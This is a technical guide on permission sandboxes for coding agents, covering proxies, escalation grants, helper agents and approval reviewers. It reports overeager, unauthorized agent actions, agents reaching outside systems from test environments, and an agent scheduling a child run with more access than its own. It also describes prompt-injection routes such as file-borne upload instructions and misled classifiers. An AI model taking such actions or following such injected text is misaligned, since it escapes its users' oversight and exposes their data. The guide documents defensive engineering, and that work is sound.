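Even a connection that really goes to an allowed host may do harm. Claude Cowork needs access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the machine's own session token. The company now treats allowing a domain as permitting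 everything that anyone can do there.

The same applies to a package index. The orders project needs to download packages, but a public index may also accept uploads. Sandlock can limit a host to particular HTTP methods and paths, so a rule could permit downloads and refuse uploads if the proxy decrypts the traffic. A small amount of data could still leave in the URL of a download request, so the secrets should still be hidden.

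### Changes to the boundary in 2026

In 2026, agents at several laboratories reached external systems from test environments, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing while they added safeguards. The product changes that Anthropic has described in detail also address other failures, such as the flaws in folder trust.

Between June and October 2026, Claude Code's documentation also added descriptions of several stricter controls. A user can make the proxy refuse every unlisted host without asking, and a project's files can't switch this off. In auto mode, a command can specify extra hosts it needs, which, if approved, are reachable only until that command ends. If a user forbids retries outside the sandbox, a project can no longer override that setting. If an administrator forbids them, Claude Code also ignores any list of unsandboxed commands in the project's files.

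Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor proved dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed. A team building a harness should expect the same and spend most of its review on the code it wrote to connect these mechanisms.

### Installing first and working offline

A project needs network access to install its packages but not to run its unit tests. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex separates these steps. During setup, the container has network access and any secrets the user has configured, such as a password for a private package index. OpenAI removes the secrets when setup ends, and the agent then works offline unless the user turns on internet access for that environment. An offline agent that followed malicious instructions in a test log would have no access to those secrets and no way to send the source code out.

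The setup phase remains exposed because installation scripts run with access to both the network and the secrets, and anything they leave behind is still present when the agent starts. The team should therefore pin exact package versions in a file that the agent can't change and provide only the secrets that the installation needs.

A local harness can copy this arrangement. For the orders project, the controller installs the packages into `/opt/orders-env` with access to one package index, makes the folder read-only, and then runs the tests with the network off. If the agent adds a dependency, the controller has to repeat the installation, and a person should see the new package's name before it does. Sandlock's supervisor can similarly cut off the network within a single run, when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng use the program's name only as a signal for this change, since hostile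 code can rename a tool.

Some work needs credentials in both phases. Claude Code on the web, as Anthropic described it in October 2025, keeps the user's git credentials outside the sandbox. Git inside the sandbox uses a limited credential to sign in to a proxy, which checks that a push goes only to the configured branch and then attaches the real token.

### Ordinary checks that break

A strict profile will stop some honest checks. The last column of this table gives the narrowest repair that should work.

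| Check | Why it fails | Narrowest repair |
|---|---|---|
| A test that starts a local web server | The sandbox blocks local ports | Run the server and the test in one sandboxed command, or allow one local address and port |
| A linter or build with a shared cache | The cache is outside the writable folders | Move the cache into the project or the temporary folder |
| An integration test with a database | Most database drivers ignore the proxy | Relay one port in the sandbox to a disposable database |
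| A test that starts containers | It needs Docker's socket, which in effect gives control of the host | Have the controller start the container and offer only its port |
| A browser test, or another tool with its own sandbox | One sandbox usually can't start inside another | Run that tool in a separate container or virtual machine |
| Jest, a JavaScript test runner, with the Watchman file watcher | Watchman doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox | Run `jest --no-watchman` |

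Allowing writes to the shared cache would also fix the second case, but a test could then plant a file there that an unsandboxed build later uses. Adding the database's hostname to the list of allowed destinations isn't enough, because the driver never contacts the proxy. The relay lets the integration test reach only the port it needs on the programmer's machine.

The quickest fix for a command that fails in the sandbox is to run the whole command outside it. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested this for every `docker` command, but its October documentation warns that such an exemption covers everything the tool can do. Exempting only `docker compose` still leaves a gap, because that command follows a project file that the agent can rewrite. If a check needs more access only once, a temporary exception is better than a change to the sandbox profile.

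Running the whole harness in a container can break the sandbox that the harness puts around each command. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox setting for this situation. The setting exposes information about other processes, and Anthropic recommends it only where the outer container already provides enough isolation.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, because commands inside the sandbox no longer need approval. This is a real benefit if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic didn't measure whether they do.

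The figure also doesn't measure safety, because it doesn't count harmful actions that the sandbox stopped or missed. A harness that removed every prompt would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report the measurement period, the number of users or the method. At that time, Claude Code prompted users before most commands, so a team that already has allow rules for its tests would probably see a smaller reduction.

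### What a profile can't control

A sandbox doesn't check whether an allowed action serves the command's purpose, so a test can still delete work inside the project. Claude Cowork can mount a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them, though overwriting a file can destroy just as much work. Sandlock has a more complete remedy: it can collect a command's changes in a separate layer for the user to keep or discard. It can't retrieve data the command has already sent over the network.

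Files written inside the sandbox may run later outside it. For example, the agent could change a `Makefile`, and the programmer might then run `make` in an ordinary terminal. Protected paths cover the files the harness's developers thought of, but a project's build scripts have to stay editable. The controller's clean copy helps with the final checks. For everything else, the programmer should read changed files before running them or run them in the same sandbox.

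Many harnesses have tools that don't run as separate commands. In Claude Code, the tools that read and edit files or fetch web pages follow permission rules, not the sandbox, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A sandbox rule that hides the staging password from pytest therefore doesn't stop the agent's file reader from opening it. The team needs a matching rule for each such tool, and Joshi tests these rules by trying several spellings of a hidden path in every tool that accepts a path. These tools should also follow symbolic links before they check a path, because a link inside the project could lead to a file outside it.

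Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Claude Code's documentation is unusually detailed, and it shows how much depends on settings. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox unless the setting `failIfUnavailable` is on. For unattended runs, it is safer to put all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic suggests, because one boundary then covers the file tools and hooks as well as the tests.

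## Granting extra permissions for one command

The sandbox profile for the orders project blocks the repair from connecting to a test database and downloading from a package index. An escalation allows this access only for the command that needs it, and usually only while it runs, whereas loosening the profile would allow it for every command.

### From a blocked command to a withdrawn grant

1. The command fails inside the sandbox, or the model declares beforehand that it needs more access.
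2. The controller names the missing permission as exactly as it can, for example "connect to port 5432 on this machine".
3. The controller checks the permission floor. If the request lies outside F, it refuses without asking anyone.
4. A person or a reviewing model decides.
5. The controller issues a grant and runs the command in the same sandbox with that permission added.
6. When the command ends, the controller stops any processes it left behind and withdraws the grant.
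7. The controller records the request, the decision, the result and the withdrawal.

Step 2 can be difficult because a blocked command seldom reports the real cause. A database driver may give the same "connection refused" error whether the sandbox blocks the port or the database is down. The sandbox's own log is more reliable. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a proxy lets the agent read from GitHub but not write to it. The log entry for a failed write gives the type of request, its path and the reason for the refusal. From this, Claude Code works out that the network policy, not the access token, caused the failure. A controller can build the approval request directly from such an entry instead of relying on the model's guess.

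Granting a permission only after a command fails without it shows that the command needs it, but this wastes a run and may leave work half done. The model can avoid this by declaring the permission in advance, though it may request more than the command needs. Declaring in advance makes sense for a package installation, which obviously needs the network, while a test can usually be tried without extra permissions first.

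A grant for the missing package might look like this (the format is only an illustration):

```
command     = ["pip", "install", "--require-hashes", "-r", "requirements.txt"]
folder      = "/work/orders"
adds        = ["connect to the package index", "write to /opt/orders-env"]
ends        = "when this command and its child processes end"
depends_on  = "requirements.txt, SHA-256 3f9a..."
approved_by = "user, 14:02"
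```

The controller should write this record before the command starts. Joshi's harness logs side effects before they run so that it can recover after a crash. A controller that logs grants the same way can find and withdraw any that were open when it stopped.

An escalation adds an action to G in the formula for the permission floor. Because grants end, G changes over time, and Gₜ is the set in force at time *t*. A grant that the controller issues at time *s* and withdraws at time *c* belongs to Gₜ only while *s* ≤ *t* < *c*.

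### Width, resource and lifetime

A grant's scope has three dimensions: which commands may use it (width), what those commands can reach (resource), and how long it lasts (lifetime).

| Dimension | Choice | Repeated questions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | The identical command | One after every change, even an added option | That command, with whatever files it loads |
| Width | A prefix such as `pip install` | Few | Every package and option that can follow the prefix |
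| Width | A whole tool, such as the shell | None | Everything the tool can do |
| Resource | One folder | One for each further folder | Its contents and, with write access, any program that later runs from it |
| Resource | One destination | One for each further host or port | Anything a client can do there |
| Resource | One credential | One for each further service | Anything the account behind it may do |
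| Lifetime | Once | One for every run | Ends with the command |
| Lifetime | A session | One per session | Every later matching command, including those after the agent has read hostile text |
| Lifetime | Permanent | None | Every future session, whatever the project contains by then |

It makes sense to narrow the resource a grant covers before narrowing its commands or lifetime. If the agent runs the integration test 20 times in a session and each grant lasts for one run, the person gets 20 identical questions and probably stops reading them. A session grant that lets any pytest command reach the disposable database's port needs one question and exposes only test data. Limiting access to the staging password to one command and one run doesn't help much, because that command can copy the password the first time it reads it.

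A prefix can cover more than it appears to. *approvals and sandbox*, a page in the documentation of a third-party library for controlling Codex, describes several possible answers to an approval request. A program can decline, accept a file change for the session, or accept a command and add a permanent rule. The sample code adds a rule for every command that begins with `uv run`. Because `uv run` starts whatever program follows it, this "prefix" covers nearly everything. The sample only illustrates the programming interface, but people copy samples. (If the program supplies no code for answering, the library declines every request, which is a sensible default.)

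Joshi requires the harness to show what a standing grant covers before saving it. On a phone, where the full text may not be readable, "always allow" should therefore count as "allow once". People also need a way to revoke a standing grant. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents let users change their policies over time, an option largely missing from the research proposals they surveyed.

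### Leaving the sandbox, and where to save a grant

A sandbox with an added port still limits the damage if the grant is too wide, but a command run outside the sandbox can do anything the user's account can. Joshi therefore applies a standing grant to run outside the sandbox only to the byte-identical command. If the model changes a hostname, adds a wrapper or even inserts a space, the harness prompts for permission again. Joshi tests this by saving a grant and then changing one byte of the command.

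Codex rules can't express such a narrow grant. They match the beginning of a command, so a rule that spells out a whole command still matches when the model adds arguments at the end. OpenAI still recommends these rules for specific exceptions outside the sandbox. If a command regularly needs to run outside the sandbox, it is safer to approve each run or have the controller run it as a named check with fixed arguments.

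A harness can save a grant in one of three places:

- Session memory is the simplest. The grant disappears on restart, which costs another question.
- A project file lets a team share grants, but anyone who can write to the repository can add one, and so can the agent if it can edit the file.
- A file that only the person can write is the safest place for permanent grants.

The third choice needs some care even if the sandbox blocks writes to the file, because, as Joshi points out, a settings command in an unattended run could still add an allow rule. The controller should also save full paths, because a grant to write to "the current folder" covers a different folder after the agent changes directory.

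### When files change after the approval

Suppose a person reads `requirements.txt`, finds one new package in it and approves the installation. Before the command starts, the agent adds a second package to the file. The command itself is still byte-identical, but it now installs a package that nobody approved.

Rashidi's review names "authorization is checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes behind the problems in its 39 papers. It also describes a study of agents that check a file or web page and then act after it has changed. A combination of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% of executed runs. That leaves two-thirds of them, so it is better to have the controller repeat the check:

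1. When someone approves the request, the controller records the arguments, the working directory, the environment and a hash of each file on which the decision relied.
2. Immediately before the command starts, it computes them again.
3. If anything differs, the approval no longer applies, and the controller asks again.

A file can still change between step 2 and when pip reads it. To close this gap, the controller can copy the approved list to a folder the agent can't write to, check that the copy's hash matches the approved one, and have pip install from the copy.

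The controller should hash only what an approval depends on. When a person lets the integration test reach a disposable database, they are approving access to a port, so the approval still holds if the code changes later. Approval to run a command outside the sandbox does depend on the code. Nobody can reliably list every file that a test run will import, so test runners should not have standing grants to leave the sandbox.

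### Permission profiles and extra permissions in Codex

A Codex permission profile sets the normal limits for a session. As of July 2026, a profile could extend another and list only the differences, but no profile could extend the built-in full-access profile. Configuration files at different levels can add to the same profile. For example, a user's file can add folders to a profile defined in the organization's file, so the profile's name alone does not show what it permits.

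The orders project could have a separate profile for installing packages:

```
[permissions.orders-install.filesystem]
":minimal"             = "read"
":tmpdir"              = "write"
"/opt/orders-env"      = "write"
"/srv/orders/approved" = "read"

[permissions.orders-install.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.orders-install.network.domains]
"pypi.org"               = "allow"
"files.pythonhosted.org" = "allow"
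```

The two hosts belong to PyPI, the main public index for Python packages. The profile gives no access to the project folder, because pip needs only the approved package list. OpenAI notes that `enabled = true` doesn't start the proxy by itself, so a team should confirm that Codex blocks an unlisted host before relying on the host list.

Making `orders-install` the default profile would apply it to every command in the session. Running the installation command through `codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile orders-install` applies the profile to that command alone. As of May 2026, OpenAI described `codex sandbox` as a way to test the sandbox, but a controller's script could also use it.

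The model can also request extra permissions during a session. *Agent IDE* (Hurd, 2026), a copy of the Codex source code, describes the first version of this feature, from February, which let the model ask to run a command inside the sandbox with an additional permission, such as writing to a specific folder. Cunningham, in *codex-rs*, lists the three choices that a shell command then had: use the session's sandbox unchanged, stay in it with wider permissions for that command, or request to run outside it. Cunningham also reports that a function whose name suggested it detected requests for additional permissions also returned "true" for requests to leave the sandbox. Similar features should keep these two types of request separate in the code and in the approval prompt.

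An approval also has to include the limits that should apply when the command runs. In another change to *codex-rs*, Bolin describes an execution path where an approval could trigger a rerun but could not pass on the sandbox settings. Scripts that had declared limited permissions could lose their sandbox on a rerun or when Codex reused an approval from earlier in the session. The change attaches the sandbox settings to the approval.

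According to *shell escalation*, Codex later kept extra permissions for a command, turn or session as partial additions, separate from the full profile. (A turn is the agent's work in response to one message.) The controller can therefore withdraw an addition without having to reconstruct the original profile. Merging additions into the profile still needs care, because a more specific path in a Codex profile can reopen part of a denied folder. A team that builds its own system should make sure that an approved path can't reopen part of a folder the floor protects.

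As of May 2026, users could also set OpenAI's granular approval policy to reject all requests for extra permissions automatically, while still being asked about other actions.

### Letting a command use a credential without holding it

A command can keep what it read before its grant was withdrawn. For example, a test that receives an access token can save a copy and use it after the grant ends. Credential brokering avoids this by keeping the token in a separate program that acts on the command's behalf, like the git proxy in Claude Code on the web. As Anthropic described it in October 2025, the proxy checks the repository and branch before it attaches the real token.

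A malicious test could copy the limited credential that git uses inside the sandbox, but its requests would still have to pass these checks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the real GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the session's virtual machine.

This protection doesn't cover other secrets. Anthropic warns that any command in a cloud session can read the environment variables configured for it, and that cloud environments have no dedicated store for secrets. It advises against putting API keys in those variables.

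OpenClaw, an open-source agent, handles GitHub credentials differently when it runs commands locally. It validates the selected profile immediately before each process starts, puts that profile's token in the process's environment and clears the other GitHub token variables. The late check means that an outdated profile doesn't stay in use, but the process holds a real token. Ending the process removes the variable without cancelling the token, so tokens used this way should expire quickly. (The documentation for OpenClaw and for Anthropic's cloud sessions carries no date, so check the current versions.)

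Brokering also can't ensure that a permitted request is harmless. The proxy checks where a push goes, but a push to the right branch can contain a changed build script. If the team's build server automatically runs that script with its own secrets, the agent's code can reach secrets that the proxy doesn't handle. Builds of the agent's branches should therefore run without those secrets.

### Ending access when a subtask ends

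Some subtasks take several commands. A grant for each one would mean too many questions, while a session grant would last too long. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a controller that ends access with the subtask that needed it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from an API file through to a serialization file:

1. A written contract lists the files that are available at the start, those the agent may request, those it may never use, and the events that end each grant.
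2. The agent starts with the API file, its test and the test command.
3. It requests the serialization file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues handles. A handle is a token that works for one file, one type of access and one grant period. The request itself does not read or change the file.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's tools and rejects any later attempt to use them.

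Access can end or renew only through a trusted event, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, a step in the surrounding workflow or a person's decision. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, its access doesn't change. After access to a file ends, the file's name may remain in the conversation, but the agent needs a new grant to open the file again.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to reread a file after its subtask had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In a separate scripted test of six late writes, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version permitted every one. Withdrawal worked as designed in these tests, but the other version was bound to allow every attempt because it had no withdrawal step.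 The results don't show how often an agent would misuse leftover access, and Santos-Grueiro says the live tests don't estimate how often attacks succeed.

On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents completed 87% of runs with PORTICO's grants, compared with 97% under a fixed allowlist and 21% when they could use only the initial files. Across 42 further combinations of task and model setup, agents succeeded in 31 when grants were withdrawn and in all 42 when they were not. Some grants ended too early, some contracts had no trusted way to renew access, and some models didn't request a new grant. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write.

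PORTICO also hides handles that the agent may not currently use. In one set of runs, this reduced blocked requests from 84 to 67 compared with a version that showed a broad list of options. In another set, PORTICO had 48 blocked requests and the other version had 39. Neither version carried out a forbidden action in either set, so refusing forbidden requests at the time of use is what matters, and hiding the options may or may not help.

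For the orders project, the grant for the database port could end when the integration test passes. The test might never pass, so the grant also needs a time limit, and it should be easy to renew. The controller has to check the grant immediately before each action takes effect. Otherwise, an action approved just before the grant ended could take effect afterwards. PORTICO's experiments handled one request at a time, so they did not test this case.

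### Helper agents

Many harnesses let an agent, the parent, start a helper, which is a second agent with its own conversation. A helper might write tests while its parent repairs the orders page. A helper should never have a permission that its parent lacks. If Aₜ(*x*) is the set of actions that agent *x* may run at time *t*, the rule is Aₜ(helper) ⊆ Aₜ(parent) for every *t*. Withdrawing a permission from the parent therefore withdraws it from the helper too.

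The controller has to work out the helper's permissions itself. Joshi describes an agent that schedules a child run with a stronger mode than its own. This can happen if the harness takes the mode from the model's request. Joshi also describes a command that a helper started early and that keeps running after someone stops the parent, so the controller must record which agent started each process.

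Most helpers should get fewer permissions than the maximum allowed. For example, a helper that reviews code needs only read access, so it shouldn't receive the parent's one-time permission to install a package.

This rule doesn't stop a helper from asking its parent to do something that the helper can't. This is known as the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority uses it on behalf of one with less. Rashidi describes SEAgent, which addresses the problem by tracking how information moves between agents and tools. A simpler precaution is to treat a helper's message as data that never counts as approval. If a helper's message leads the parent to request an escalation, the approval request should name that helper.

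Helpers can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. For example, a helper that can read private data can leave it in a shared folder, where another helper with network access can upload it. Before approving network access for one helper, the controller should check what the others can read and whether any of them can write to a folder that this helper can read.

### Four ways to install the missing package

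Suppose the package the integration test needs is malicious. Its code can run during installation and again whenever a test imports it. The table is for a sandbox that works as intended and hides the login keys and the staging password.

| Arrangement | What the package could read | What it could change | What it could send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Everything the user's account can read, including the login keys and the staging password | Any file the account can change, plus data in services it can reach | Anything, to any address |
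| Package index open for the session | The project and the installed packages, during installation and every later test | The project, except protected folders, and the installed packages | Project data, in requests to the index, until the session ends |
| Package index open for one command | The same | The project during installation and later tests; the installed packages during installation only | Project data, in requests to the index, during that installation only |
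| Installation by the controller, then offline work | During installation, the package list and other packages; during later tests, the project | During installation, the installed packages; during later tests, the project | During installation, requests to the index without project data; afterwards, nothing |

Full access requires no approvals but exposes everything. Opening the package index for the whole session requires one approval, but every test that imports the package can then send out source code, including code the agent writes later. Granting access for one command requires the person's approval for each installation, but later tests run offline.

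A one-command grant adds network access to the normal sandbox profile without removing any permissions, so the installation can read the project while it is online. The controller can instead use a separate profile, such as `orders-install`, which has network access but can't read the project, so malicious code never has both at once. This only works if each installation starts with an empty temporary folder. Otherwise, the package could save source code there during a test and send it out during the next installation.

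When the controller installs packages, it also doesn't need to ask about those the team has already approved, but the agent has to wait for a review of each new one. This delay is acceptable for a project that adds packages only occasionally. A one-command grant is a good alternative when the controller can't install the package itself.

In the orders project, the controller handles the installation, so the integration test needs only one more grant, for the port of the disposable database.

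## Deciding who answers approval requests

The integration test still needs one approval, to connect to the disposable database's port. The controller can send the request to a person or a reviewing model, or it can refuse all such requests automatically. A person knows what the project is for but gets tired of answering requests. A reviewing model avoids this problem, but it can lack important facts, and hostile text can distort its decisions. Automatic refusal blocks every dangerous request of this kind, but it also blocks necessary work.

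### How carefully people answer

People who answer many similar requests start approving them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The figure in August was 97%. As of June, a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of those prompts were harmless, so a comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of single permission requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and file comparisons give a reviewer the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. People may also reject plans more often because they would prefer a different approach.

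Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

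Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both testers and auto mode, 110 dangerous commands would have run, instead of 116 with auto mode alone. If testers and auto mode had missed commands independently, testers would have blocked 13.6% of auto mode's 116 misses, or about 16. They blocked six, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably also harder for people to recognize as dangerous.

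Letting a person overrule auto mode's blocks could do much more harm, since testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. The study didn't test showing someone only the blocked requests, but that person would get few of them, each with a warning, and would probably take more care.

In this study, Anthropic tested its own product. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer could catch all 1,053 dangerous commands by refusing everything.

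People did better in a shorter test with plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. They had more reason to pay attention than a programmer usually has, because the list was short and many of its actions were unwanted.

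A second group answered only the ten requests that a model passed on. These included all seven unwanted requests, and the group blocked 53.9% of those seven. Fewer prompts therefore brought no visible benefit in so short a session. A third group wrote rules first and set 114 of 140 rules to "ask". They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that those rules sent back to them. Yan assigned late recruits only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. An "ask" rule postpones a decision, which the person may then make less carefully.

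*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of how reviewers tire to argue that asking a person about more actions can make an agent less safe. Suppose a session has 200 requests, with eight dangerous ones spread evenly, and a person blocks dangerous requests at the testers' rates of 17% among the first 50 requests and 5% after that. Asking about all 200 stops 2 × 0.17 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.64 dangerous commands on average. If a filter passes on only 40 requests, including six of the dangerous ones, the person stops 6 × 0.17 = 1.02 on average. About seven of the eight dangerous commands still run in both cases, so asking fewer questions can't replace a sandbox.

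### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's permission rules settle many actions before any review, and edits inside the project also go ahead without one. Most other actions, including shell commands that no rule covers, go to a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. As of March 2026 it worked in two stages:

1. A fast filter reads the session and answers with a single token (a word or part of a word) that means "allow" or "block". Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs.
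2. If the filter blocks the action, the model reads the same material again, reasons step by step and gives the final verdict.

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it removes false alarms but lets through a few more actions that should have been blocked. The model compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as sending internal data outside, deleting cloud storage in bulk and switching off logging. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorized the action. An action the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized, even if it serves the user's goal.

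The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions. When shown only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

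A drawback of this design is that the classifier may not see the code a verification command runs. When the agent writes a new `conftest.py`, the contents appear in a tool call and the classifier can evaluate them. If the file came with the repository, its contents reach the session only as a tool result, so the classifier has to evaluate `pytest tests/integration` without them. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some facts about the workspace, such as uncommitted changes before a destructive git command and whether a push goes to a public destination.

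A separate check scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the agent's prompt. An attack therefore has to get past this check, steer the agent, and then produce a tool call that the classifier accepts.

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
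|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% rests on about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous:

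- Of the 9,990 harmless commands, auto mode blocks about 40 (9,990 × 0.004). The first stage alone would block about 850.
- If the ten dangerous commands resemble the overeager actions, about 1.7 of them run. The interval allows anything from 0.9 to 3.
- If they resemble the synthetic leaks, about 0.6 of them run.

The two miss rates measure different dangers, so averaging them would be a mistake. Even if auto mode caught all ten dangerous commands, 40 of its 50 blocks would be false alarms. A single block is therefore weak evidence that the agent has done something wrong.

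In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A controller can reduce the problem by giving the reviewing model its record of granted permissions, so that the model doesn't have to infer consent from a conversation.

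Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes and the comparison includes only flagged sessions, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

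### Codex reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary

Auto-review, the equivalent feature in Codex, handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* (May 2026) lists these as requests to run a command with wider permissions, use a blocked network connection, edit files outside the writable folders, call a tool that requires approval or open a new website. Commands that stay within the sandbox run without review. Turning on Auto-review changes who answers the requests but not the sandbox's limits.

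The reviewing model in Codex receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and results. It can also run read-only checks, so it could inspect a test file before deciding. But it can also be exposed to an instruction hidden in that file or a persuasive explanation from the agent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720.

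Frequent interruptions had already led some OpenAI staff to write very broad rules. A sizable minority allowed every command that began with `python`, and one configuration file always allowed the command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

On OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that involved running remote code, exposing secrets or uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the prompt-injection figure to 90.2%, though the researchers often agreed that the extra misses were minor. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own test cases. Human and automated attackers also misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees, so a reviewing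 model can't serve as the permission floor.

The reviewing model may also fail to answer. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. This implies that the action didn't run, but that isn't stated explicitly in the documentation. A controller should treat a timeout, crash or malformed answer as a refusal, because otherwise anyone who could make the reviewing model fail could get a request approved.

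As of May 2026, a Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the reviewing model receives it as context but can still deny the retry. This is a sensible way to handle wrongly blocked actions, because correcting one mistake doesn't create a permanent rule.

### Outside tests and criticism

Two outside groups tested auto mode for Anthropic before it became the default. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in the withheld set, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld set provides better evidence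 because the combined rate includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

The prompt injection test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic is weak evidence about auto mode, because auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Without it, only about two attacks succeeded, assuming each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review reduced successful attacks from about 137 of 720 with full access to 42. The test used Codex 0.144.5, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

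Independent researchers have reported much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, reach or risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never reviewed. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

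Ji and colleagues think their results differ from Anthropic's 17% because the workloads differed, and they see no contradiction between the two. They tested an early version of auto mode, and ordinary requests are usually less ambiguous than the ones they used. Still, a team that gives vague instructions about shared systems should expect results closer to theirs. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, so a reviewing model that checks only shell commands can miss a large share of the harm.

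A second independent study concerns commands whose text gives no sign of danger. In an example from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, the command `make clean && make` deletes only build files in one project but also deletes the source code and its history in another, because the two projects have different Makefiles. Their system, Caper, lets a reviewing model see what a command does before it decides:

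1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network off. It holds back the output.
2. It condenses the record of system calls into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of secrets.
3. A reviewing model compares this report with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

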